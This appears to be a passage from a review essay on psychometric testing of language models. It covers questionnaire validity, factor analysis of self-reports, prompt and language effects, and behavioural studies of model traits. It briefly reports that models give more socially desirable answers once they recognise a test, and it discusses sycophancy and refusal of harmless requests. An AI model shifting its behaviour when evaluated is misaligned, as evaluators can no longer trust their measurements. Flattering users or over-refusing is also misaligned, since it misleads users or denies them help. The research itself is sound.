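In *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) looked for human personality factors in language models without assigning the models personas. They gave two questionnaires to 365 people in the UK, and to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo about 400 times each. One, the HEXACO-60, covers six traits, including honesty-humility. The other measures dark traits such as sadistic cruelty, with items like "I enjoy seeing people hurt". Runs of the same model differed only by chance and in temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

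GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's answers to the dark-trait items weren't related in a way that could form factors. On the HEXACO, the researchers first tested whether the expected six factors fitted. The fit was mediocre for people, but for GPT-3.5 Turbo the calculation produced impossible correlations above 1, and for GPT-4 it never reached a solution. When the researchers did not specify the factors in advance, people's answers formed plausible groups, but in both models the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items. The models' items therefore seemed to group by the direction of their wording rather than by their content.

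An evaluator who looked only at average scores would have missed this, and might have reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo was unsafe because it scored above people on sadistic cruelty and entitlement rage. But its runs with higher dark-trait scores also had higher honesty-humility scores, with correlations of about .40, whereas in people the correlations ranged from −.33 to −.57. GPT-4's correlations were negative, as in people, at around −.23. An evaluator who checked only those correlations could have concluded that the questionnaires were valid for GPT-4, even though the underlying factors made no sense.

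This doesn't prove, however, that models have no traits, because the human factors come from differences between people. If a psychologist gave one person the same questionnaire 400 times, the answers would vary with slips and passing moods, and nobody would expect six factors to emerge. Peereboom and colleagues assume that a model resembles a population, with each run drawing a different respondent, and they acknowledge that this may be wrong. They reply that even if a model resembles an individual, honesty-humility should still correlate negatively with the dark traits. That reply is doubtful, since the negative correlation also comes from comparing people with one another. It is safer to conclude that repeated runs without personas can't validate a human questionnaire, so an evaluator shouldn't count 400 runs as 400 respondents.

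### Two questionnaires, two characters

Type labels are even more fragile. In *Large Language Models Demonstrate Distinct Personality Profiles*, Heston and Gillette (2025) gave four chatbots from April 2024 a Big Five test and the Open Extended Jungian Type Scales, a free alternative to the Myers-Briggs. According to *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, ChatGPT-3.5 was classified as ENTJ, Claude 3 Opus as INTJ, and Gemini Advanced and Grok as INFJ, with statistically significant differences between the models.

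In people, thinking types tend to score lower on agreeableness than feeling types. The T in the first two labels is therefore odd, because chatbots usually score high on that trait. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality*, for instance, reports that seven models described themselves as more agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable than 70 people did.

The same conflict shows up in newer models. AI Psychometrics Lab's *Synthetic Personality Signatures of Large Language Models Under Stateless Repeated Administration* (2026) covers 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the models took the type test directly, 10 of 15 runs came out as INTJ, a type that brings to mind a reserved analyst. But all five available runs came out as ENFJ, which readers would associate with a sociable teacher, when the lab's software worked out types from Big Five scores.

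The sample is small, and the two sets of runs may not cover the same models, which could explain part of the gap. Cut-offs probably also explain some of it. Average extraversion was 81.6 on a scale from 24 to 120, not far above the midpoint of 72, so a modest change in the questions could turn an E into an I. Agreeableness averaged 104.3, which is harder to reconcile with a "thinking" label. An evaluator who needs to describe a model should therefore report trait scores, name the questionnaire, and leave out the four-letter type.

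### Six requirements for a trait

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, a literature review that came before their study of 244 models, Zierahn and colleagues used their six characteristics of a personality trait to assess language models. They concluded that the models fully meet none of the six, though some of these conclusions are better supported than others.

A personality trait should be internal to whoever has it. The review compares studies that found consistent questionnaire answers with studies in which answers changed with the test format, and concludes that the evidence is against internal traits. But a model may answer consistently because it has learned which statements people tend to endorse together, and it may answer inconsistently because it misinterpreted the format. Questionnaires are therefore poor evidence for or against internal traits. Researchers can test for them more directly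 by examining a model's internal activity.

The review calls the evidence on stability over time inconclusive. Some studies got similar scores when they repeated a test, but they didn't report how strongly the two sets of scores correlated. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) found limited stability. The review's conclusion seems right, but a model with fixed weights isn't changed by new experiences between tests, as a person may be. It changes only if its developer changes it. If an AI tutor's scores drift between March and June, the school should first ask whether the company has updated the product.

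The review's evidence on consistency across situations is stronger, but it mixes two findings. The first is that models change their answers when told to adopt a persona. This shows only that they follow instructions, as people do when asked to fill in a questionnaire as somebody else. The second is that scores change with small differences in wording or with the conversational partner. This is stronger evidence against applying human trait categories, because a trait should stay stable across such changes.

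The review also found that models share one socially desirable profile rather than differing individually. The later 3% result supports this, except for the traits and models already described.

The review reports mixed evidence on whether traits influence behaviour. Studies that assigned a personality by prompt found effects on posts, essays and risk-taking, but studies that used a model's self-reported traits found that these don't consistently predict its honesty or sycophancy. Again, questionnaires work well for differences that a prompt creates and badly for a model's default persona.

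Finally, traits should summarise behaviour fairly, and the review says that human traits fail to do this in both theory and practice. That claim is too strong, since the same team later found adapted items with sufficient content validity. The merging of four traits is a better objection, because words like "kind" and "organised" may describe an assistant well without being separate dimensions on which assistants differ. This is why Contreras and others look for traits specific to language models.

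"Fully" is also a demanding standard. Many people are talkative with friends and silent in meetings, and psychologists still find extraversion useful. The scores could still have value even though the review shows they aren't equivalent to human personality. Zierahn and colleagues accept that the tests may capture changeable patterns that matter when people work with a model.

### A rule for using a human inventory

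Using a human personality inventory is defensible when somebody has validated it on the same kind of difference the evaluator wants to report. The items must also make sense for a language model, so they usually need adapting.

| Question | Evidence needed | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Did a prompt change the personality this model expresses? | In this model, scores follow the prompted level and other traits stay fairly still | Defensible for models that pass, mostly larger instruction-tuned ones |
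| Is one model more agreeable than another? | Models differ by more than wording and repeated runs do, and the traits stay separate across models | Not defensible as a general practice |
| Is a model more agreeable than a person? | The items work the same way in models and people | Not defensible |

A developer might write three system prompts for an AI tutor, hoping that one will make it more patient. An adapted agreeableness scale is a reasonable first check if the developer has confirmed that this model's scores respond to such prompts. The developer should report that "prompt B raised the questionnaire score by 0.8 points", with the model version and the wording, rather than that "the tutor has an agreeable personality". The developer still has to look at how the tutor treats pupils.

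To choose between the two companies' tutors, the school should count the behaviours on its sheet rather than compare agreeableness scores. The scores would help only if someone showed that they differ more between the two products than within each one, and that the higher-scoring tutor treats pupils more kindly.

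## Deriving categories from the behaviour of models

Even a well-adapted Big Five questionnaire can only score a tutor on traits that psychologists found in people. Researchers can also collect behaviours on which models differ, find which ones occur together and name the groups. Zierahn and colleagues call for this approach at the end of their review. Their candidates for traits that a language model might really have include how strictly it follows instructions, its style and its ability to adapt.

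Psychologists arrived at the human traits in a similar way, starting from the dictionary. *Developing a Personality Model for Speech-based Conversational Agents Using the Psycholexical Approach* (2020), which applied the method to voice assistants, describes how Allport and Odbert collected 17,953 personality terms and later researchers removed unfamiliar and redundant ones until Goldberg had a list of 339 adjectives. The method assumes that people notice the differences that matter and eventually have words for them. People have had much less time to name the differences between chatbots, so the voice assistant researchers also looked for words in online reviews.

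### From behaviours to factors

For language models, the researcher first lists behaviours that seem to vary and writes several questions or tasks for each. After collecting responses from as many models as possible, the researcher runs a factor analysis, names each factor based on its items, and checks the result on new data. Listing and naming both depend on judgement. The analysis can't find a factor for a behaviour that nobody listed, and the researcher may choose a name that is broader than the items support.

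The factor analysis starts from a table of correlations. In this invented example, many tutors have rated how well four statements describe them.

| Statement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. I add background that nobody asked for | 1 | .64 | .14 | .14 |
| B. I end by offering more help | .64 | 1 | .14 | .14 |
| C. I decline when a request is unclear | .14 | .14 | 1 | .49 |
| D. I worry more about misuse than about being unhelpful | .14 | .14 | .49 | 1 |

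Tutors that agree with A tend to agree with B, and tutors that agree with C tend to agree with D, but a tutor's answer to A only weakly predicts its answer to C. Factor analysis explains this by assuming two dimensions that nobody observes directly. Each statement has a loading, which here is its correlation with its own dimension, and two statements on the same dimension should correlate at the product of their loadings. Loadings of .8 for A and B give .8 × .8 = .64, and loadings of .7 for C and D give .7 × .7 = .49. If the two dimensions correlate at .25, any statement from one pair should correlate with any statement from the other at .8 × .25 × .7 = .14, as in the table.

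Replacing six correlations with four loadings and one correlation gains little. The method is more useful for 240 statements, which have 28,680 correlations between them, too many for any reader to find the groups by eye.

The calculation doesn't name the factors. A and B could belong to "verbosity" or to "eagerness to help", and the table fits both. It doesn't fix the number of factors either, because real correlations are never this neat and every extra factor improves the fit a little. The signs of the correlations can also mislead. If A were worded "I stop once I have answered", tutors that answered honestly would give it a correlation of about −.64 with B, but tutors that agreed with whatever they read could make the correlation positive.

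### A questionnaire written for language models

Contreras carried out the whole procedure, starting with 12 kinds of behaviour that earlier research describes as varying between models, such as refusing harmless requests, hedging, apologising and adding unwanted detail. For each he wrote 20 statements, about half of them reverse-keyed, and five scenarios, for 300 items in total. The statements describe actions rather than feelings. He avoided "always", "never" and wording that sounds like a confession, since models uniformly deny doing anything "unnecessarily". One item on refusals therefore reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

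He gave every item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, each time in a fresh conversation. He used 15 of the runs to find factors among the 240 statements and kept the other 15 to check them. The statistical rule he had registered in advance gave 19 factors, many of them small and hard to interpret. He instead compared solutions with five to nine factors and chose the five-factor solution because it was the most stable and easiest to interpret. He then kept the 100 statements that had a loading of at least .40 on one factor and less than .30 on all the others.

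| Factor | Statements | Intended meaning of a high score | Alpha | Congruence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | Adapts to the user, structures answers, engages | .972 | .976 |
| Deference | 26 | Stays in scope, withholds judgment | .974 | .973 |
| Guardedness | 16 | Refuses ambiguous requests, is cautious | .936 | .968 |
| Boldness | 10 | Original, confident, opinionated | .930 | .957 |
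| Verbosity | 19 | Adds disclaimers, preambles and offers | .940 | .961 |

Alpha measures how closely a factor's statements agree. Congruence compares the loadings from the two sets of runs, and researchers usually treat two factors as the same if it is .95 or more. The values in both columns are very high, but both sets of runs came from the same 25 models. These models gave such consistent responses that their factor scores in the two sets correlated at .965 or more. High congruence was therefore to be expected, and it doesn't show whether another 25 models would produce the same five factors.

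Contreras partly tested that by repeating the analysis 17 times, leaving out a different developer each time. In every run, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed with their factor. But the Verbosity factor depended heavily on OpenAI's four models, and its congruence fell to .611 when they were left out.

The five factors also reproduce the full set of correlations poorly. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want more than .90, the strict version of the five-factor model scored .528 and a more flexible version .646. Contreras points out that the index tends to fall as the number of statements grows. A shortened version with six statements per factor reached .813, which is still below .90. Given a sample of 25 models and 240 statements, he doesn't claim that the five factors hold for other models.

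The questionnaire has no sycophancy factor because the statements Contreras wrote about sycophantic agreement and honest disagreement didn't group together. The nine that were kept fell into four different factors. For example, voicing agreement with an opinion the model doesn't share belongs to responsiveness, where it lowers the score, while softening criticism until the message is lost belongs to verbosity.

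### Comparing the answers with behaviour

Contreras next checked whether the questionnaire predicts how models behave. He wrote 20 casual messages like those users send, four for each factor. In one, someone plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, which tests whether the model defers or objects. Another asks only when the Roman Empire fell, which tests whether the model rambles. He collected five replies from each model to each message, 2,500 in total.

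Three model judges rated all of them, skipping models from their own developers, and 151 people rated 300. Both groups used the same five statements, such as "The AI provided more information than what was asked for." Contreras then averaged the ratings for each model and correlated the averages with the models' questionnaire scores.

| Factor | Questionnaire and people | Questionnaire and judges | People and judges |
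|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and judges largely agreed about how the models behave, but the models' descriptions of themselves were almost unrelated to those ratings. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, because Contreras estimated that they were reliable enough for a perfect questionnaire to correlate with them at between .55 and .78, depending on the factor. The mismatch on guardedness is the most telling, since people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five factors. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it among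 the most guarded.

Most of the 20 messages, such as a question about litter boxes, give a model no reason to be guarded, so they may be a poor test of whether the questionnaire measures caution. On the four messages meant to bring out guardedness, the correlation rose to .35, but those messages provided a median of only seven ratings per model, and the estimate could easily be due to chance. On the four responsiveness messages, the correlation fell to −.42. A larger set of messages might show that the questionnaire measures caution, but there is no good evidence for that yet.

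Verbosity seems to be the exception, with a correlation of .40 where the noise in the ratings allows at most .56. Much of this correlation may come from GPT-5.4 Nano, which scored 3.7 standard deviations below average on self-reported verbosity and which people also rated the least verbose of the 25 models. In the scores Contreras published for each model, the correlation is about .35 with this model included and about .11 without it. Self-reported verbosity also failed to predict the number of words in a model's replies (.12), so a school that wants a concise tutor would do better to count the words.

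The responsiveness result is a reason for caution about checking a questionnaire against model judges alone. Questionnaire scores correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but at .18 with people's ratings of the same behaviour. When Contreras adjusted for the length, formatting and exclamation marks of the replies, the correlation with the judges did not fall. He suggests that judges and tested models may share a trained idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. The difference between the two correlations is only just statistically significant, and would not be significant after correcting for having tested five factors, so the evidence is tentative.

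### Response bias in the five factors

Contreras concludes that self-report is at fault, because he had removed the other possible cause, the traits borrowed from humans. Judging from his scoring key, another possibility is that some of the factors partly measure a habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

Within each factor, every statement counts in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness score by disagreeing with any of 29 statements, and its verbosity score by agreeing with any of 19. This makes sense if all the statements in a factor have the same meaning, which is mostly true for verbosity but not for responsiveness. One responsiveness statement is "I treat user instructions as a starting point rather than a fixed specification". Another says that the model follows instructions exactly, even when it thinks a different approach would work better. No consistent way of treating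 instructions would lead a model to reject both, but a habit of disagreeing would, and it would raise the model's score. Gemma 3 27B had the lowest responsiveness score, 1.49, which means that its average answer to the 29 statements was 4.51 out of 5. It agreed with nearly all of them, including statements that contradict each other.

Deference has a related problem. Scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.98, so the average answers ranged from 4.02 to 4.99 before Contreras reversed them. All 25 models generally agreed with the 26 statements, many of which describe good practice, such as matching the length of an answer to the question. The models differed in how often they chose "strongly agree" over "agree", which is weak evidence that the less emphatic ones are deferential.

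The correlations between the models' factor scores fit the same explanation. A general tendency to agree would lower responsiveness and deference and raise guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The three largest correlations all have the expected sign: −.64 for deference and guardedness, −.63 for responsiveness and boldness, and .43 for responsiveness and deference.

Response bias is unlikely to explain the results fully, since a single habit should produce one factor, not five. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may have inflated the alphas. He reports that forward-keyed and reverse-keyed statements within a factor differed by at most 0.22 points, but the difference could also be small if some models tend to agree and others to disagree. He has therefore not ruled out response bias, and it looks likely for responsiveness.

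If the deference score reflects how emphatically a model agrees with pleasant statements, we shouldn't expect it to match a rating of whether the model deferred to a user about a steak. The low correlation would then come from a misleading name as well as from inaccurate self-description. An evaluator shouldn't use the score under either explanation, but a researcher trying to repair the questionnaire needs to know which is right.

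Scores on such questionnaires depend heavily on the direction in which each statement is counted. In an earlier version of the analysis, Contreras forgot to reverse the statements with negative loadings. The resulting guardedness scores correlated at −.42 with the corrected ones, so models that had looked guarded tended to look unguarded after the correction.

### Adjectives, actions and choices

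Other researchers have avoided asking models about themselves. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* comes closest to the dictionary method. It uses 400 interview-like interactions with various models, whose behaviour was rated on adjectives that people commonly use to describe personality. Factor analysis of the ratings produced antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion and simple-mindedness. Only conscientiousness has a Big Five name, which supports the suspicion that human traits don't carry over unchanged. But the method could only regroup adjectives for describing people, so it couldn't discover a behaviour that has no trait word, such as adding needless disclaimers.

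*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) studies agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools. The researchers measured features of what the agents did and wrote while working, for instance when an installation failed because a compiler was missing. Features of the agents' actions formed two factors that explained 78% of the variance, and features of their language formed four that explained 71%. The five factors in Contreras's questionnaire explained only 31%, but the comparison is unfair to him because he started from 240 varied statements and later discarded more than half of them. The agent study also found that some models, such as GPT-4o, are talkative, while others, such as the GPT-5 Codex models, are terse. Its smallest factor, "absolutist", covers words like "never" and "always" and was the least stable when the researchers left out some tasks.

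Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026), in *Same Voice, Different Lab*, told nine models to adopt one of two traits, such as "poetic" or "structured", and answer a message without revealing which trait they had chosen. A model judge decided which trait each reply showed. After 10,256 such choices per model, the researchers ranked 144 traits using the Elo system, which rates chess players by whom they beat.

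The models mostly preferred the same traits, with "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" among the favourites. On average, two models' rankings correlated at .76. The rankings differed most for traits in the middle. This is partly unavoidable, because a trait can only have an average rank near 1 if every model ranks it near the top. Even so, the ranks of "poetic" had a standard deviation of 36.8, compared with about 42 for random ranks. The remaining differences between models seem to be largely stylistic.

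The method can also detect changes between model versions. "Poetic" fell from 29th place for GPT-4o to 124th for GPT-5.1, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th. These shifts fit users' complaints that the newer GPT-5 models were colder.

All nine models placed "sycophantic" among their bottom 15 traits. This shows only that models don't choose to be sycophantic when offered the word. A model tutoring a pupil can still call a weak essay brilliant, even if it would never pick the label. The choices are closer to behaviour than questionnaire answers are, because a judge reads an actual reply, but the model is still responding to the name of a trait.

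### Choices in concrete situations

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, left out trait names and wrote 3,200 scenarios, each with two sensible courses of action, to cover 20 patterns of behaviour. For organisation, for example, a model could sort everything into fixed categories first or start with a loose arrangement and adapt it. Neither option is obviously more virtuous, so a model can't score well simply by choosing what sounds good. The scenarios use four settings: the model decides for itself, advises a user on everyday life, advises on a task or carries out the task.

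Within a setting, the profiles were very stable, and those from two halves of the scenarios correlated at .93. Between settings, the average correlation was .76, with a low of .37. The two advice settings correlated at .89, but a model's choices for itself correlated less strongly with how it carried out tasks (.63). For a typical pattern, the share of choices at one pole varied by 23 percentage points across the four settings. An AI tutor that advises pupils to plan their essays carefully may therefore not plan much when it writes one. An evaluator who reports a single score for "organisation" should say which setting it comes from.

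Liu and colleagues also compared the scenario results with questionnaire answers on the same 20 patterns. The gap averaged 22.7 percentage points and was widest for negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. On this pattern, the models often described themselves as more impulsive than their choices in the scenarios were.

Next they tried to change each pattern by altering the model's internal activity. They wrote two rationales for each scenario, one for each course of action, ran both through the model and recorded the activity. The average difference in activity between the two kinds of rationale gives a direction, v, which the researchers call a behavioural mode axis. Replacing the activity h at a chosen layer with h + cv pushes the model towards one course of action or the other, depending on the sign of the number c. When they built the axis from final answers instead of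 rationales, adding it often caused unwanted changes as well, such as a dismissive tone.

This is a useful test of a category, because a pattern that researchers can shift without disturbing much else is probably more than an arbitrary collection of answers. But it can't show that these 20 patterns are the right ones. Although Liu and colleagues measured the patterns in models' behaviour, they took them from human psychological scales for conscientiousness, risk-taking, conformity, honesty and impulsivity.

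### Which categories recur

| Work | Evidence | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Contreras | Models' descriptions of themselves | Responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness, verbosity |
| *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* | Adjective ratings of interviews | Antagonism, spirit, conscientiousness, negative introversion, simple-mindedness |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Actions and wording during tasks | Two factors for actions and four for language, with differences in talkativeness, certainty and absolutism |
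| Krishna and colleagues | Choices between named traits | 144 traits, with the widest disagreement on stylistic ones such as poetic and playful |
| Liu and colleagues | Choices in scenarios | 20 patterns from human scales, such as organisation, obedience and ethical risk |

How much a model says is the best candidate for a recurring category. It appears as verbosity in Contreras's questionnaire and as talkativeness in the agent study, which used entirely different evidence, and people and model judges agree about it reasonably well. Style is the next best candidate, since boldness includes unexpected phrasing and creative risks, and the models that Krishna and colleagues tested disagreed most about traits like "poetic". Confidence may be a third, but Contreras groups it with originality while the agent study links it to first-person reporting, so the two studies may be measuring different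 things.

Caution and compliance recur across studies, but mostly in name. Contreras found guardedness and deference in models' answers, while Liu and colleagues measured risk-taking and obedience because existing human scales included them. Negative introversion might be another name for terseness, or it might be coldness. No one has run these tests on the same models, so matching traits across the lists still risks a jingle fallacy, the mistake of treating different traits as the same because they share a name.

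The studies also partly agree on what models have in common. Contreras interprets Responsiveness, which draws on 11 of his 12 starting categories, as a broad "good assistant" factor. It resembles the single dimension into which four Big Five traits merged when Zierahn and colleagues tested 244 models. The favourite traits in the study by Krishna and colleagues also describe a competent, orderly assistant. Response bias could explain part of the pattern in the questionnaires, but not the choices between traits, which didn't involve agreeing or disagreeing with anything.

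None of the five lists is ready to serve as a standard taxonomy, but the school can use them when filling in its definition sheet to check whether it has missed a behaviour that pupils would notice. If the school adds verbosity, it should define the category by what the tutor writes, such as the number of words before the answer and the number of offers after it, and exclude the tutor's self-assessment from the score.

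## Giving a questionnaire and checking that the scores repeat

A developer may want to use a questionnaire to check whether a new system prompt made an AI tutor sound kinder. Suppose the tutor's agreeableness score rises from 3.8 to 4.0. Before crediting the prompt, the developer has to know how much the score varies when the tutor stays the same and only the way of giving the test changes.

A high Cronbach's alpha doesn't show that a model's scores will repeat, because the model can answer all the items consistently under one wording and then shift every answer under the next. The developer has to vary how the questionnaire is given and check how much the scores change.

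### Option order and prompt wording

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*, proposed a check based on option order. If an answer reflects the item, it should be the same whether the options start with "Very Accurate" or "Very Inaccurate". They gave several older base models about 1,000 items in both orders. With "Very Accurate" first, GPT-NeoX-20B chose it for 99% of the items and scored 3.38 on openness. With the options reversed, it scored 2.62. The two scores add up to 6, as they would if the model always picked the first option, because an answer worth x points in one order would then be worth 6 − x in the other.

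Chat models did better, but still not well. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, tested ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models on 300 items. They reversed the scales and used three prompt templates from earlier studies, including those of Jiang and colleagues and Miotto and colleagues. One template had lettered options, another had numbered options, and the third just asked for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 comparisons. Llama 2 70B had the fewest significant differences, with 19 of 30.

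The scores look odd, though. ChatGPT got 4.27 for neuroticism with the lettered template, while *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 1.96 for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. In one condition Llama 2 13B scored exactly 4 on all 60 neuroticism items, even though human inventories usually reverse-key some of them. Both results would make sense if the researchers averaged the answers without reversing those items. The scores would then mostly measure how readily a model agrees with statements. The study would still be evidence that answers depend on the format, but it wouldn't show how far any trait score moves.

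### One conversation or many

Serapio-García and colleagues put each item in a fresh prompt. An evaluator could instead ask all the items in one conversation, as a psychologist would with a person. This is arguably more realistic, since users of an AI tutor rarely stop after one message.

Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, tested seven models on 120 Big Five items, both in fresh conversations and in a single conversation that kept the earlier questions and answers. They ran each test three times, changing one thing between runs, and counted the items that got the same score in all three runs. In each cell below, the first percentage is for fresh conversations and the second is for the single conversation.

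| Model | Nothing changed | Option order | Instructions | Item wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 87 / 92 | 12 / 59 | 26 / 21 | 72 / 60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84 / 93 | 45 / 91 | 53 / 33 | 54 / 85 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 / 100 | 37 / 41 | 46 / 66 | 58 / 65 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100 / 100 | 24 / 43 | 26 / 33 | 28 / 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 / 100 | 8 / 26 | 39 / 17 | 55 / 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 / 100 | 33 / 36 | 13 / 77 | 47 / 73 |
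| Llama 3.1 405B | 93 / 96 | 54 / 67 | 43 / 43 | 54 / 63 |

Changing the order of the options cuts Llama 3.1 8B's agreement to 8%, compared with 4% for three random picks from five options. An evaluator who only repeated the same prompt would conclude that the model is perfectly reliable.

Keeping the history usually raised agreement. Sandhan and colleagues explain that the earlier answers act as examples and the model continues the pattern. They tested this by falsifying the history so that the model seemed to have chosen (C), the neutral option, for every earlier item. The models had originally chosen (C) two or three times in 120. With the false history, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. The researchers take the GPT result as a sign that those models also draw on an intrinsic personality, but it may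 only mean that they copy less.

A model can therefore be consistent in one long conversation because it is copying its earlier answers. Keeping the conversation history also changed the scores themselves, most of all for the two GPT models. To find out whether the scores were more accurate with or without the history, the researchers had those two models play 32 fictional characters and compared the results with human ratings of the characters. Keeping the history reduced the average error from 6.94 to 6.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 6.67 to 6.42 for GPT-4 Turbo. The history helped a little, but neither model did very well, since random answers had an error of 8.21.

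A model can also recognise a long questionnaire as a personality test. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave a 100-item Big Five questionnaire to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and varied how many items a model saw at once. Models gave more socially desirable answers once they could tell they were being tested. According to PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, asking 20 questions at a time instead of one shifted scores by more than one human standard deviation. For agreeableness, that would be roughly 0.7 points on a five-point scale, several times the gap our developer wants to interpret. Recognising the test may not fully explain the shift, because a model that answers 20 questions together can also match its later answers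 to its earlier ones.

Asking each item in a fresh conversation is therefore the better default. This doesn't show how a tutor behaves after an hour with a pupil, but asking an item after 119 others doesn't show that either. A developer who cares about long sessions should ask the items after real tutoring conversations and report those scores separately.

### Two million answers

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues ran a much larger test, called PERSIST, and collected over two million answers (*Persistent Instability in LLM’s Personality Measurements*, AAAI 2026). The abstract mentions 25 open models with 1 to 685 billion parameters. The methods section lists 29 models, including two closed Claude models used only in the reasoning experiment.

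The models answered the 44-item Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, a 27-item test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers put the questions in 250 orders and had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked. They also varied the assigned persona, switched reasoning on and off, and kept or removed the conversation history. They set the temperature to 0 in all but the reasoning experiment, to keep random sampling from affecting the results.

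For each question, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's answers across runs. Larger models were steadier, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3. A model that answers 4 nine times out of ten and 5 the other time has a standard deviation of 0.3. Trait scores vary less than single answers, because the inventory averages eight to ten items per trait. If nine items each had a standard deviation of 0.3, their average would have one of 0.1 if they varied independently and 0.3 if they all moved together.

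That is enough to blur small differences between models, but it only weakly supports the paper's broader conclusion that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour. Tosato and colleagues recognise that self-reports may not capture how instability appears in a model's behaviour.

Large models may also seem somewhat steadier than they are, because answers near the end of a scale have little room to vary. They described themselves as more agreeable and less neurotic than smaller models did, often beyond the usual human range. The questionnaires were about as unstable when their items were rewritten to suit language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

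The paper's most quoted finding is that reordering the questions can shift the scores considerably. According to a figure caption, this happens only when the model's earlier answers remain in the conversation, so starting a new conversation for each question eliminates this source of variation.

Keeping the history made the 19 models below 50 billion parameters much more variable and the four larger ones steadier. Compared with reordering, paraphrasing made the four larger models more variable and had no significant effect on the smaller ones. The paper reports p-values below .001 for history and .01 for paraphrasing, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test it used can't produce a p-value below .125 from four pairs of values, so the researchers must have counted many questions per model as separate pairs. Because only four large models were tested, the results are good evidence about those models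 but not about large models in general.

The history result seems to contradict Sandhan and colleagues, who mostly found that history helps. But history also made the smallest model in their study, Llama 3.1 8B, less consistent when they changed the instructions, the item wording or the temperature. They also kept the questions in the same order in all three runs, so each item followed much the same conversation every time. In a small model that copies its earlier answers, one early difference can affect the rest of the test.

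### Reasoning and temperature

Tosato and colleagues found that, in most cases, models answered less consistently when they reasoned first. Answers varied more with reasoning switched on in Qwen 3, DeepSeek and Claude models, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models varied more as the reasoning effort increased. Reasoning also made most of the models more confident in each answer, among those where the researchers could measure confidence. The researchers suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then commits to the answer that follows from it. An evaluator therefore can't use a model's confidence as a substitute for repeating the test.

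In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, reasoning effort and temperature changed the spread of Big Five scores but hardly changed the averages. However, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) found in *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* that neuroticism and extraversion were sensitive to temperature.

Both results are plausible. If a model gives option 4 a probability of 51% and option 5 a probability of 49%, it always answers 4 at temperature 0, but its answers average 4.49 at temperature 1. Temperature makes little difference when one option is far more likely than the others. Temperature 0 is useful for isolating the effect of a change in wording, but it hides near ties. To describe how the product behaves, the developer should use whatever temperature and reasoning mode pupils get.

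### Language

*Cultural bias or universal traits?* (2026), a study in *Royal Society Open Science*, gave five models a 60-item Big Five inventory in English and Chinese, 30 times in each language. PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article on the study, adds that one of the models, Mistral's Le Chat, also took the inventory in French. ChatGPT-4o averaged 4.74 for openness in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese.

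Translation could explain a gap between languages, since a Chinese item may be slightly easier or harder to agree with than the English original. But translation alone should push all models in the same direction, so the opposite shifts suggest that the models also differ. Scores may vary even within one language. UOC's *ChatGPT changes its personality in response to the language used* describes a study in which ChatGPT's apparent personality also varied between English speakers from different countries, in line with national stereotypes.

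How much scores change between languages depends on the model. *Beyond BFI* (2025) measured optimism and pessimism through the words that models associate with comedy and tragedy. GPT-4o gave nearly the same results in English and Chinese, but Llama 3.1 70B's pessimism score was 0.30 in English and 0.47 in Chinese.

*The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs* (2025) re-examined a study in which GPT and the Chinese model Ernie gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. Based on replications with more models, it argues that the pattern is an artefact of particular models and task designs, so it would be premature to call these differences cultural. A school whose pupils write in two languages should still test the tutor in both and report the scores separately, because an average would not show how the tutor behaves in either language.

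### Statements or scenarios

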